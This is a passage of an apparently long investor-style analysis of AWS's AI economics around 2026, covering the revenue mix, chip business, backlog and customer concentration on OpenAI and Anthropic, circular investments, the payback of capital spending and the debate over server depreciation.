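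AI spending does increase customers' use of AWS's core services, but Amazon has published little evidence of how much. On the July call, its chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, said that when customers invest in AI, Amazon sees "a corresponding increase in core consumption", and that he expected the link to strengthen. He didn't say how much core revenue comes with each dollar of AI revenue. The best specific example is Meta's agreement, announced in April, to use tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, for work including AI agents. (A core is one of the processing units inside a CPU.) According to the letter, two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, and Amazon refused because other customers needed it.

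Amazon doesn't publish a growth rate for core services either, but its figures put limits on it. Jassy said in July that AI revenue was growing by "triple-digit percentages", which means it had at least doubled in a year but grown no more than elevenfold. If the AI run rate was $25 billion, it must have been between $2.3 billion and $12.5 billion a year earlier, when AWS's total was $123 billion. That means the rest of AWS grew by between 19% and 30% over the year and supplied at least half of AWS's total growth. If AI revenue was well above $25 billion, core growth was slightly lower.

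All of AWS, including AI, had grown 18% in the second quarter of 2025, so growth in core services had very probably sped up, as it should have if AI was increasing their use. But AI may not have been the only cause. Jassy gave another reason, that more companies were moving their older systems out of their own data centers. Olsavsky pointed out that some of them were doing so to use AI, which makes the two causes very hard to separate.

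If the link between AI and core services is as strong as Amazon believes, it also increases the risk. A fall in AI spending would reduce revenue from both, so core services would not be a safe $300 billion business.

### Bedrock and the shift to inference

Bedrock's growth is Amazon's main evidence that companies other than the labs are buying AI. Bedrock processed more tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined. Customers' spending on it rose 170% from the quarter before. On the July call, Doug Anmuth, a J.P. Morgan analyst, noted that customers had spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined.

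Amazon reported that by the third quarter, the number of tokens was nearly 17 times as high as a year earlier, and Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much. Together, these figures don't show how much the price of a token changed, because the token figure covers all of Bedrock's customers and the spending figure covers only the Fortune 500.

The division could be misleading even if no price changed. Suppose Fortune 500 companies used a quarter of Bedrock's tokens in 2025 and seven times as many a year later. With prices unchanged, their spending would also be seven times as high. If everyone else's use grew about 20-fold, total tokens would grow about 17-fold. Prices also differ a lot between large and small models, and between text a model reads and text it writes. So even if both figures covered the same customers, the average price could fall just because customers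 had moved to cheaper models.

The price matters because a 17-fold rise in tokens could bring in much less than 17 times the revenue. Amazon has not disclosed Bedrock's total revenue. Jassy called it the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history and said it could become as large as EC2, the server rental service, according to Millward. He expects that within two or three years, six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of companies' work. Customers would then want a single place to switch between them, which Bedrock offers. But if one lab stayed far ahead, customers would have less need for a choice of models and might buy directly from that lab.

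Jassy also said in October that inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. This is encouraging for the forecast because a lab can postpone training its next model, but it has to pay for inference for as long as people use its products. In 2025 Jassy had predicted that spending would move from training towards inference, and it evidently has. But he said in the same October call that large companies were still very early in using inference at scale, so much of this revenue probably comes from a few popular AI products and from the labs, which need inference to run services such as ChatGPT and Claude.

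### Amazon's chips

Besides Trainium, Amazon designs two main families of chips for AWS. Graviton, introduced in 2018, is a CPU that competes with Intel's. Nitro handles networking, security and other background jobs inside AWS's servers.

Amazon says Trainium2 offers about 30% better "price-performance" than comparable GPUs. Each dollar would buy about 30% more work, so the same job would cost about 23% less. Amazon says Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of 2026, is 30% to 40% better than Trainium2. Multiplying the two figures would give Trainium3 an advantage of 70% to 80% over GPUs, but Nvidia has also released better chips, so the real gap is probably smaller. Amazon also says Graviton offers up to 40% better price-performance than rival CPUs.

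Amazon made all of these measurements itself. According to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the October earnings call, Amazon said that customers using Trainium and Graviton had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. If customers spent about $6.25 billion on Amazon's chips that quarter and saved $2 billion, they got about 32% more for their money, which fits the other claims. But Amazon may have calculated the savings from its price-performance figures, in which case the agreement is not evidence for those figures.

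Customers' choices are better evidence. Amazon says that 98% of the 1,000 largest EC2 customers use Graviton, and more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips AWS received in the year to April were Trainium. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to using Trainium on a very large scale. But many customers still want Nvidia's chips. In October, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* that AWS was deploying another 2 million Nvidia GPUs.

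Amazon put the run rate of its chip business at over $20 billion in April and over $25 billion in July. CP24 (2026) reported that the April figure was double the $10 billion announced with the fourth-quarter results. But Amazon's $10 billion figure covered only Trainium and Graviton, while the April figure also included Nitro, so at least some of the increase may come from adding Nitro to the total.

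This revenue is already part of AWS's total. SiliconANGLE (2026) described it as coming from renting out servers that run on Amazon's chips. The next table shows where different purchases would appear, based on how Jassy describes AI and core services.

| What the customer rents | In AWS revenue? | In AI revenue? | In chip revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with Nvidia GPUs | Yes | Yes | At most a small part, for Nitro |
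| Server with Trainium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graviton server that runs an agent's tools | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

A customer who pays $100 for a Trainium server adds $100 to AWS revenue, $100 to AI revenue and up to $100 to chip revenue, but Amazon receives only $100. Adding July's three run rates gives about $219 billion, but AWS's actual run rate was $169 billion.

Jassy also wrote that if the chip business were a separate company, selling this year's chips to AWS and others, its run rate would be about $50 billion. That is higher than its actual run rate because a seller records the whole price at once, while AWS collects rent over many years. If Amazon could sell a chip for $10,000 or rent it out for $3,000 a year for five years, renting would bring in $7,000 less this year but $5,000 more in total.

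The $50 billion figure is a useful measure of how many chips Amazon makes. For comparison, Nvidia's data center business took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026. But Amazon isn't missing out on $50 billion in revenue, because most of the hypothetical sales would be to AWS, and payments between parts of Amazon don't count as company revenue.

The chips help Amazon's profits more than its revenue. Jassy expects Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital expenditure once it is widely used, and to make AWS's operating margin several percentage points higher than if AWS relied on other companies' chips for inference. Cheaper chips raise revenue only if they attract customers to AWS or if lower prices lead customers to buy much more computing.

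Selling chips to other companies' data centers would change this. The letter called such sales "quite possible". In July, Jassy said there was a "real chance" of them (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*), and in October he said they would begin in late 2027. He expected a "very significant business", but Amazon named no buyer, price or quantity, according to Ehsan.

Chip sales to outside buyers would be new revenue if those buyers would never have rented the chips from AWS, and they would count towards the $600 billion if Amazon reported them as part of AWS. But the supply of chips is limited, so each one Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out. Jassy acknowledged that renting out a chip can bring in more revenue and free cash flow over its five or six years of use than selling it. Selling it would bring the money in sooner, at a time when Amazon was spending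 more cash than it earned. But it would make AWS's growth harder to sustain, because a rented chip brings in revenue every year, while Amazon would have to sell another chip each year to keep its sales level.

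## November 2025 to October 2026: the contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and others

In his April letter, Jassy wrote that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch". He said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity it would fund, citing OpenAI as an example. AWS's backlog nearly tripled in the year to September 2026. That growth is Amazon's best evidence that demand will last beyond the next few quarters, but much of it came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which count Amazon as a large investor.

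### The backlog from $200 billion to $578 billion

| Date | Backlog | Change | Large contracts signed since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | $200 billion | | |
| March 31, 2026 | $364 billion | +$164 billion | OpenAI, $38 billion and then $100 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $496 billion | +$132 billion | Anthropic, at least $110 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $578 billion | +$82 billion | OpenAI, Meta and others, amounts undisclosed |

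OpenAI signed its first contract with AWS in November 2025. It would have raised AWS's backlog from $200 billion in September to about $238 billion by the end of the year, not counting other new contracts or the work AWS completed in the meantime.

The March figure comes from Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators. The figure covers contracts with original terms of more than one year, and most of the total belongs to AWS. It excludes pay-as-you-go customers and any spending above a customer's commitment.

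According to the same report, Amazon's new agreement with Anthropic came after March 31, so the larger commitment entered the backlog in the second quarter. It may have added less than $110 billion, because the agreement amended an older one and the March total may already have included some of Anthropic's spending. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) defines the September total the same way and again attributes most of it to AWS.

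### What the customers agreed to

| Customer | Commitment to AWS | Length | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first contract | $38 billion | Several years | Not stated in the filing |
| OpenAI, enlargement | $100 billion | 8 years | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium, starting in 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium |
| Meta | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Tens of millions of Graviton cores |

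The industry measures AI capacity by the electricity it uses, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon reported both Trainium capacities in its first-quarter results. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power for all its customers in 2025, so Anthropic alone could eventually use more than that.

Anthropic's contract is the best documented because the company is preparing to list its shares and must describe its large obligations to investors. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the $110 billion minimum. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

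AWS's contracts with both labs also oblige it to meet terms on the performance of its chips, though Amazon hasn't published those terms. Some of the backlog therefore depends on Trainium chips, including unreleased versions, working as well as Amazon promised.

Anthropic's $110 billion minimum looks small for 5 gigawatts of capacity. Over ten years, it comes to $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with $6.25 billion for OpenAI's $100 billion enlargement if OpenAI uses 2 gigawatts for all eight years. The comparison is crude, because both labs will start with less than their full capacity and OpenAI's $100 billion may cover more than Trainium. But it suggests that Anthropic would pay far more than the minimum if it took all 5 gigawatts. AWS could therefore earn much more from the contract than its backlog shows, but it could also build a lot of capacity that Anthropic has no obligation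 to use.

On the April earnings call, Jassy said customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. This sum overlaps with the backlog and shouldn't be added to it. OpenAI's contract expansion and Anthropic's minimum commitment total $210 billion, so the two labs probably account for most of it. By October, commitments for both Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year, according to 鲍, but Amazon gave no new total.

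Futurum Group's *Amazon Q2 2026* treats the labs' Trainium contracts as validation from large AI buyers. The contracts are evidence that the chips work, since a lab that trained its models on poor chips would fall behind its rivals. They are weaker evidence of the chips' commercial appeal, because Amazon was investing in both labs when they signed. Uber and Pinterest, which have also adopted Trainium, are much smaller users but more independent of Amazon.

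Meta is the most important customer, apart from the labs, whose contract Amazon has described in any detail. Amazon said Meta signed another agreement in the third quarter, as did Nvidia, Salesforce, Oracle and Verizon. The amounts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether these contracts are close in size to the labs'. In his April letter, Jassy also mentioned several agreements that Amazon had completed but not announced.

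### How backlog becomes revenue

Suppose a customer commits to spending $10 billion over five years. The backlog rises by $10 billion when the customer signs, but AWS earns nothing until it provides the capacity. If the customer uses $1 billion of computing in the first year, AWS records $1 billion of revenue and the backlog falls to $9 billion.

The contracts in the March backlog had an average of 5.5 years left, weighted by value. Dividing $364 billion by 5.5 gives about $66 billion a year, or 44% of AWS's run rate at the time. By September the average had risen to 6.1 years, which gives about $95 billion a year, or 51% of the run rate. The backlog grew by 59% over those six months, but the yearly figure grew by 43% because the new contracts were longer.

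Revenue won't arrive in equal yearly amounts, however, partly because some contracts are shorter than others. Dividing their total value by the average time remaining can therefore understate revenue in the near future. If AWS had two $100 billion contracts, one with two years left and one with nine, the average would be 5.5 years, and dividing $200 billion by 5.5 would give $36 billion a year. But if both customers spent evenly, AWS would receive $61 billion in each of the first two years and $11 billion a year for the next seven.

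OpenAI will start using its Trainium capacity only in 2027 and will add to it gradually, so it will probably spend more in the later years of the contract than in the early ones. Construction delays would push that spending back further. Amazon also warns that the timing of revenue depends on how much customers use and on its own performance, and that revenue can continue beyond a contract's original length.

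If AWS earned $95 billion a year from the September backlog, that would be 16% of the $600 billion in Jassy's March forecast. The whole backlog, $578 billion, is less than one year of revenue at that level. Little of it will be left by the forecast year. OpenAI's eight-year contract expansion should end around 2034, and Anthropic's minimum expires in April 2036. AWS would have to earn most of that year's revenue from contracts not yet signed or from customers who never sign long contracts. The backlog does make fast growth in the late 2020s more likely.

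### Dependence on two customers

Amazon doesn't publish each customer's share of the backlog, but the announced contracts allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's first two contracts come to $138 billion and Anthropic's minimum is $110 billion. Together they equal $248 billion, or 50% of the June backlog and 43% of September's. The true shares could be lower, because the labs have already used some of the computing they committed to buy, or higher, because OpenAI's third-quarter agreement had no published value.

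Microsoft has disclosed more about its dependence on OpenAI. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that Microsoft's backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, reaching $678 billion, and that excluding OpenAI it grew 25%. The backlog a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts grew to about $461 billion, which leaves $217 billion, or 32% of the total, for OpenAI. This is a minimum, because any OpenAI contracts in the earlier backlog would make OpenAI's current share larger.

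On the July call, Amazon said AWS's $496 billion backlog was about 2.5 times as large as a year before, according to VectorShift, so the earlier figure was about $198 billion. Without the labs' $248 billion, the June 2026 backlog would also have been $248 billion. Growth would then have been 25% instead of about 150%, the same as Microsoft's rate without OpenAI.

Subtracting the same $248 billion from September's total leaves $330 billion, which is 65% more than AWS's entire backlog a year earlier. Three months before, the equivalent figure was 25%. Jassy described the backlog as diversified on the October call, according to 鲍's account, and he may well be right. But AWS added $82 billion in those three months, so either companies outside the two labs signed unusually large contracts or much of the increase came from OpenAI. Amazon could settle the matter by publishing growth with and without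 the labs, as Microsoft did for OpenAI.

AWS had the smallest backlog of the three large clouds in June, as Tunguz points out. The next table compares each company's backlog with its cloud run rate.

| June 2026 | Backlog | Cloud run rate | Backlog in years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $678 billion | $237 billion | 2.9 |
| Google Cloud | $514 billion | $99 billion | 5.2 |
| AWS | $496 billion | $169 billion | 2.9 |

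Microsoft's backlog and revenue include office software and other products that AWS doesn't sell, so its row is only roughly comparable. Tunguz attributes AWS's position to Microsoft securing OpenAI's business before Amazon did. Relative to revenue, AWS's backlog was level with Microsoft's, and Google Cloud's was much larger than either.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, along with $110 billion to Amazon. Adding OpenAI's contracts with AWS and the minimum estimate of its contracts with Microsoft brings the total to about $630 billion, or 37% of the three companies' combined June backlogs. The percentage is approximate because Anthropic may have made some of its commitment to Google after June. If either lab got into trouble, its other suppliers would lose business at the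 same time as AWS.

### Amazon's investments in the labs

Amazon invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, and both labs pay AWS. Critics call such arrangements circular because a cloud company can help create the demand that it then reports as growth. This criticism has some force here because Amazon's filing directly links one of its investments to the computing it delivers.

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and another $5 billion after the end of March 2026. It also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can draw only as AWS delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity. Anthropic gives Amazon notes or shares in return. By October, Amazon's filings listed $18 billion invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That probably leaves up to $15 billion still to be invested.

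Amazon's arrangement with OpenAI is larger. Amazon bought $15 billion of preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026 and agreed to buy another $35 billion. It can buy the rest at any time, but must do so once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, subject to some conditions. The agreement lapses if Amazon hasn't invested the money by the end of 2028.

Suppose Amazon pays $1 for new Anthropic shares. Its cash falls by $1 and its investments rise by $1, so it records no expense. The payment doesn't reduce free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus only purchases of property and equipment. Anthropic then spends the dollar on AWS. AWS records $1 of revenue and, at its 2025 operating margin, about 35 cents of operating income. The dollar also counts as cash from operations, so it raises free cash flow. Amazon has its dollar back, less the cost of providing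 the computing, and still owns the shares.

AWS earned this revenue by using chips and electricity that it could have sold to somebody else, and the accounting follows normal rules. But if the shares later became worthless, Amazon would in effect have given the computing away, although AWS would have reported a profit on it.

Amazon's investments in the two labs are too small to explain the whole backlog. Past and promised investments total at most $83 billion, while the labs have committed to spend $248 billion on AWS. The original $8 billion predates these contracts, so at most $75 billion, or 30% of the commitments, could help pay for them. Even if the labs spend all of that on AWS, they must find the other 70% elsewhere.

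Amazon's money could matter much more in the early years, though. Anthropic's minimum averages $11 billion a year, so the $20 billion facility could cover nearly two years of it. The addition to OpenAI's contract averages $12.5 billion a year, so $50 billion would cover four years of it. If the labs used Amazon's money first, it could support a noticeable part of AWS's growth until about 2030 and then run out well before the $600 billion target.

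Amazon's gains on these investments are separate from AWS's revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded gains of about $16.8 billion on Anthropic, or 42% of its pre-tax profit, as the lab's value rose and some of Amazon's notes converted to shares. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, put non-operating income at $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from investments. Amazon's operating income that quarter was $27.5 billion.

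None of these gains appear in AWS's revenue, operating income or backlog. They raise Amazon's net income and earnings per share, which can fall just as easily. In the third quarter of 2026, operating income rose 61% from a year earlier, but net income fell slightly because the 2025 quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. AWS's operating income is therefore a much better guide to Jassy's forecast than Amazon's net income.

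### The labs' ability to pay

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence against the circular funding objection. Sean reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, so Anthropic could have paid its entire computing bill from customer revenue and had $7.1 billion left. The average minimum it owes AWS is about 16% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace.

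Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. A business that uses Claude through AWS's Bedrock pays AWS, which passes on Anthropic's share, and Anthropic spends some of that on AWS. This loop is less worrying than the investment loop because the money comes from an outside customer. But the same dollar may count towards AWS's revenue twice, once when the customer pays and again when Anthropic does.

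Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its backers besides Amazon include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and venture capital firms, according to Fortune (2026). Your AI Reference (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026, about two months after OpenAI raised $122 billion. OpenAI's total probably included Amazon's purchase of its stock. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also sell computing or chips to the labs they fund, so money that looks independent from Amazon's perspective can still be circular for the industry.

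Anthropic is growing quickly, but it has signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same pace. Its cash would easily cover the difference for now. But its computing costs rose by 77% in the quarter, much faster than its sales. If both grew at the same rates for another quarter, computing would rise from 58% of revenue to 70%.

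OpenAI has published less. Jassy's April letter cited reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate was approaching $30 billion, and $12.5 billion a year for AWS would be over 40% of that. The $12.5 billion excludes OpenAI's first AWS contract and the $217 billion or more it seems to owe Microsoft. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows several times over or investors keep supporting it. Both are plausible given the labs' recent growth. But OpenAI's commitment is larger than Anthropic's and, on the available figures, riskier for AWS.

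### If a lab could not pay

A lab in difficulty would probably try to renegotiate before it stopped paying. AWS could insist on the full minimum, or it could agree to spread the same commitment over more years, which would preserve most of the backlog but slow its revenue. A clause that makes Anthropic pay for unused capacity protects AWS well if Anthropic has money but needs less computing, and far less if Anthropic is short of cash.

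If both labs stopped paying, the undelivered part of their contracts would disappear from the backlog. AWS would not have to reverse revenue for work the labs had already paid for, but its current revenue would fall. If the labs were paying the averages of $11 billion and $12.5 billion a year, losing both would cut AWS's September run rate from $184 billion to about $160 billion. AWS would still be 22% larger than a year earlier, but it would have lost almost half of the year's growth. The loss would be greater later in the decade, once the labs were using more of their capacity.

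AWS could rent the empty capacity to other customers. In July, Jassy said that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet all its demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). In October, he said that short-term capacity on an older generation of Trainium was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year. If one lab failed because its customers had moved to a rival, the rival might take over much of the lab's computing capacity.

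A wider fall in demand for AI would be much harder for AWS to absorb. Google and Microsoft would also be trying to fill data centers that the same labs had left empty, so prices would probably drop. Customers would also need to adapt their software before they could use Trainium, whereas many already use Nvidia's chips.

Amazon would lose money on its investments at the same time. At the end of March it valued its Anthropic holdings at $74.2 billion, over nine times the $8 billion it had paid, and it recorded tens of billions more in investment gains in the second quarter. A write-down would reduce Amazon's net income but not AWS's results. The assets Amazon could draw on would also be worth less just as its cloud business weakened.

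Amazon could stop ordering servers within months, but some of its costs would continue. At the end of March it had signed $106.3 billion of leases that had yet to begin, for data centers and other property and equipment. By the time of the third-quarter results, the total had reached $165 billion, according to Sean.

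## July 2026: the $1 trillion forecast and how the spending is meant to pay back

On July 30, 2026, Amazon reported that AWS had grown 37% in the second quarter. Jassy told investors on the earnings call that AWS had the potential to become a $1 trillion business, a higher figure than he had given employees in March. He also explained, in more detail than before, how Amazon expects to recover its spending, which had just risen to about $220 billion for 2026 because memory chips cost more.

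### From a few hundred billion to $1 trillion

Jassy said Amazon had once thought of AWS as a business of a few hundred billion dollars, but now believed "it will be at least double that". He added that it could reach $1 trillion a year "in time", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In March he had given AWS only "a chance" of doubling the old expectation, but by July he was treating that as likely.

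Jassy gave no date for reaching $1 trillion in July, though in October he put it five to ten years away. Without a date, the forecast is almost impossible to test. From July's run rate of $169 billion, AWS would need to grow 19.5% a year to reach $1 trillion in 10 years, 12.6% to reach it in 15, and 9.3% to reach it in 20. The last rate is barely higher than the 8.8% that the old $300 billion expectation required.

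The July remark also follows almost directly from the March one. If AWS grew 15% a year and reached a $600 billion run rate in March 2036, another four years at that pace would take it past $1 trillion. In July, Jassy added an account of who would buy the computing and why supplying it would be profitable.

### The barbell

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked on the call whether Amazon could start to slow its spending on data centers in 2027. Jassy replied that customers had already reserved most of that year's capacity and quite a bit of 2028's. He then again described AI demand as a barbell, as he had in February, with AI labs at one end, companies using AI to save money at the other, and little demand yet in between.

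The labs' end also includes a few very successful products, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT. The middle is the software companies already run their businesses on, such as an airline's booking system or a bank's lending system, along with the new businesses that startups will build.

The $1 trillion figure depends on the middle. The largest contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed with AWS together average about $23.5 billion a year, or 2.4% of $1 trillion. If both labs spent five times as much, they would supply only 12%.

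According to VectorShift's transcript, Jassy was unsure whether the middle would match the labs' "wildly steep trajectory", and there are good reasons to expect slower growth. Labs raise money specifically to buy computing, and more computing directly improves what they sell. A bank already has a working lending system and has to test any replacement and satisfy its regulators before switching. Jassy said earlier in the call that agents need security, memory, identity and monitoring, and that the difficulty of putting these together reliably had "stalled many production deployments". He was introducing an AWS product meant to solve this problem, so he had a reason to stress it, but the problem also plausibly explains why the middle is still so small.

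A slow middle would hurt the returns on current spending more than the $1 trillion forecast, which had no deadline. Amazon is paying now for data centers that will open in 2028 or later, beyond the period that existing reservations mostly cover. If the middle arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, AWS could still reach the forecast revenue, but some of those buildings could sit half empty for years.

### Two capital cycles

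Jassy divided the spending into data centers and the equipment inside them. Amazon starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install any servers. Once the building opens, it can earn revenue for 30 years or more, and Jassy said Amazon would not have to repeat that initial investment.

Servers and networking equipment have a much shorter cycle. Amazon typically buys them a few months before putting them to use, and they take "a little less than three years" on average to break even. Jassy said their useful life is at least five to six years, so they should generate cash for two or three years after breaking even. A building that lasts 30 years would house five or six generations of servers. The later generations should be more profitable than the first because the building will already be built.

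This division explains much of Jassy's confidence. If demand weakened, Amazon could stop buying servers within months, and he said it would, but it could do much less about a half-finished data center. Jassy didn't say how the $220 billion divides between the two, so investors can't tell how much of it Amazon could cancel quickly. AWS has also signed contracts that oblige it to deliver capacity to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which limits how much server spending it could cut.

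The claim about five or six generations is the least tested part of the argument. AWS launched in 2006, so it has never run a data center for 30 years. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, writes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that new chips "may need new buildings, power and cooling". If each generation of servers requires an expensive refit, Amazon will have to spend part of the initial capital again.

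The three-year break-even has slightly more support. Jassy's figure was an average for all servers and networking equipment, so it was possible that ordinary servers paid for themselves quickly and AI servers did not. In October, AWS's finance chief, John Felton, gave a payback time of about three years for AI servers specifically, according to TraderZeitung's *Amazons KI-Kalkül!* (2026). Both figures come from Amazon, without the calculations behind them.

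### What a three-year break-even is worth

Suppose Amazon spends $100 on servers, which then bring in $35 of cash at the end of each year. Amazon breaks even after 2.9 years, which matches Jassy's description. Whether the servers are a good investment depends on how much cash they bring in after that. The yearly return in the table is the interest rate at which a $100 bank deposit could pay out the same amounts and end with nothing left.

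| Years in use | Total cash received | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $105 | 2.5% |
| 4 | $140 | 15% |
| 5 | $175 | 22% |
| 6 | $210 | 26% |

A server that lasts five years is an excellent investment, but one that lasts only three returns less than many savings accounts. The fourth and fifth years supply nearly all of the return, while a sixth adds only about four percentage points. The argument over whether Amazon's spending will pay off is therefore mostly about how much a server earns in its fourth and fifth years.

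The example ignores taxes, borrowing costs and idle servers, and it assumes that a server earns as much in its last year as in its first. It also treats the $35 as what remains after paying for electricity, staff and repairs, but Amazon has not published how it computes break-even and might be counting something else. If the $35 were revenue and running costs took $10 of it, the servers would take four years to break even and would return only 8% a year over five years.

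The example also leaves out buildings. Suppose the $100 of servers need a data center costing $30 (an invented figure), and Amazon pays for it two years before the servers start running. If the building were useless after the first five-year generation of servers, the whole project would return about 9% a year, compared with 22% for the servers alone. If it housed six such generations, each costing and earning the same as the first, the return would be about 14%. A long building life therefore raises the return considerably, but even on Jassy's assumptions, including the buildings brings it well below what the servers earn alone.

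### Why free cash flow can fall while every investment pays

Chang (2026) reported in *AI's payback math* that Amazon's free cash flow over the 12 months to June was slightly negative, for the first time since 2023. Jassy said investors should expect this when AWS grows this fast, as he had argued in his April letter.

A company buys the same kind of servers, which return $35 a year for every $100 spent, starting the year after purchase. It spends $100 in the first year, doubles its spending each year until it reaches $800 in the fourth, and then holds it there. The last two columns show its free cash flow if the servers last five years and if they last three.

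| Year | Spending on servers | Free cash flow, five-year servers | Free cash flow, three-year servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 2 | $200 | −$165 | −$165 |
| 3 | $400 | −$295 | −$295 |
| 4 | $800 | −$555 | −$555 |
| 5 | $800 | −$275 | −$310 |
| 6 | $800 | +$5 | −$100 |
| 7 | $800 | +$250 | +$40 |
| 8 | $800 | +$460 | +$40 |
| 9 | $800 | +$600 | +$40 |

If servers last five years, every purchase returns 22% a year, yet free cash flow gets worse for four years in a row. Each year's spending exceeds all the cash coming in from earlier years' purchases. Free cash flow starts to recover as soon as spending stops growing, and by the ninth year the company has $600 left over annually. Jassy is right, then, that a company can have negative free cash flow while making good investments.

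It is equally compatible with bad ones. For the first four years the two columns are identical, although the company with three-year servers is earning almost nothing on its money. Free cash flow doesn't distinguish the two companies until the oldest servers reach their fourth year and spending has leveled off. Most of what Amazon has bought for AI is newer than that. According to Amazon's results, its purchases of property and equipment rose 61% in the 12 months to June 2026, while cash from operations rose 33%. Amazon is still in the early rows of the table, and Jassy's answer to Nowak suggested that it would stay there through at least 2027.

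### The dispute over how long AI servers last

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known from the book and film *The Big Short*, accused the large cloud companies of exaggerating how long their equipment would last. Their accounts had commonly assumed that servers would last three or four years, but by then they usually assumed five or six. According to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

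The $100 of servers from the first example illustrate his worry. If a company expects them to last six years, it records $16.70 of depreciation a year. With $35 of cash coming in each year, it reports an annual profit of $18.30. If the servers turn out to be worthless after three years, the true cost was $33.30 a year and the true profit was $1.70. The company would have reported more than ten times what it earned, and would then have to write off the remaining $50 at once.

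Amazon has both lengthened and shortened its estimates of how long its equipment will last. In the third quarter of 2024, a longer assumed life for its data center assets added two percentage points to AWS's operating margin, according to Fortune (2024). Then in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years back to five, because AI was making technology develop faster. It also recorded charges of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same few weeks, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Critics took the contrast as proof that executives can pick whatever number suits them.

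Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, disagrees. A useful life is the time a particular company plans to use an asset, so two companies with different plans can correctly give different lives to the same server. A company that is too optimistic will later have to record higher depreciation or a loss, and explain it. Cooper is right that the extensions aren't evidence of fraud. But Amazon cut its own estimate for essentially the same reason Burry doubts everyone's, and it did so before most of the current spending.

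Cooper's own concern is the accounting rules. International rules require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, but American rules don't. Suppose half the cost of a server is chips that last four years and the other half is equipment that lasts eight. For every $100 spent, annual depreciation would initially be $18.75 if the parts were depreciated separately, but about $16.70 if the company used a single six-year life. An honest company could therefore report somewhat low depreciation in the early years.

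The best evidence against Burry is that customers are still paying for old chips. In February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip and that these servers were completely sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest were about five years old. Jassy's October remark that short-term prices for older Trainium chips had risen is stronger evidence, because it concerns price as well as demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also argued that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

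These observations support a useful life of five years more than one of six, but all of them were made during a shortage, when customers who can't get enough new chips will rent whatever is available. Rajgopal accepts that rents on old chips are evidence about their useful lives, but warns that prices swing with shortages and gluts, so rents at any one time can mislead. Garman also didn't say what an A100 rents for compared with its price when new, and a fully booked server can still earn much less than it used to.

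Progress in chips suggests how quickly earnings from older ones could fall once supply catches up with demand. If Trainium3 does 35% more work per dollar than Trainium2, the midpoint of Amazon's claim, customers free to choose between them would pay about 26% less than before for the same work on Trainium2. AWS would still pay as much to power Trainium2, so the cash the chip earns would fall by more than 26%. Each later generation would have the same effect on the chips before it.

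### How contracts protect the fourth and fifth years

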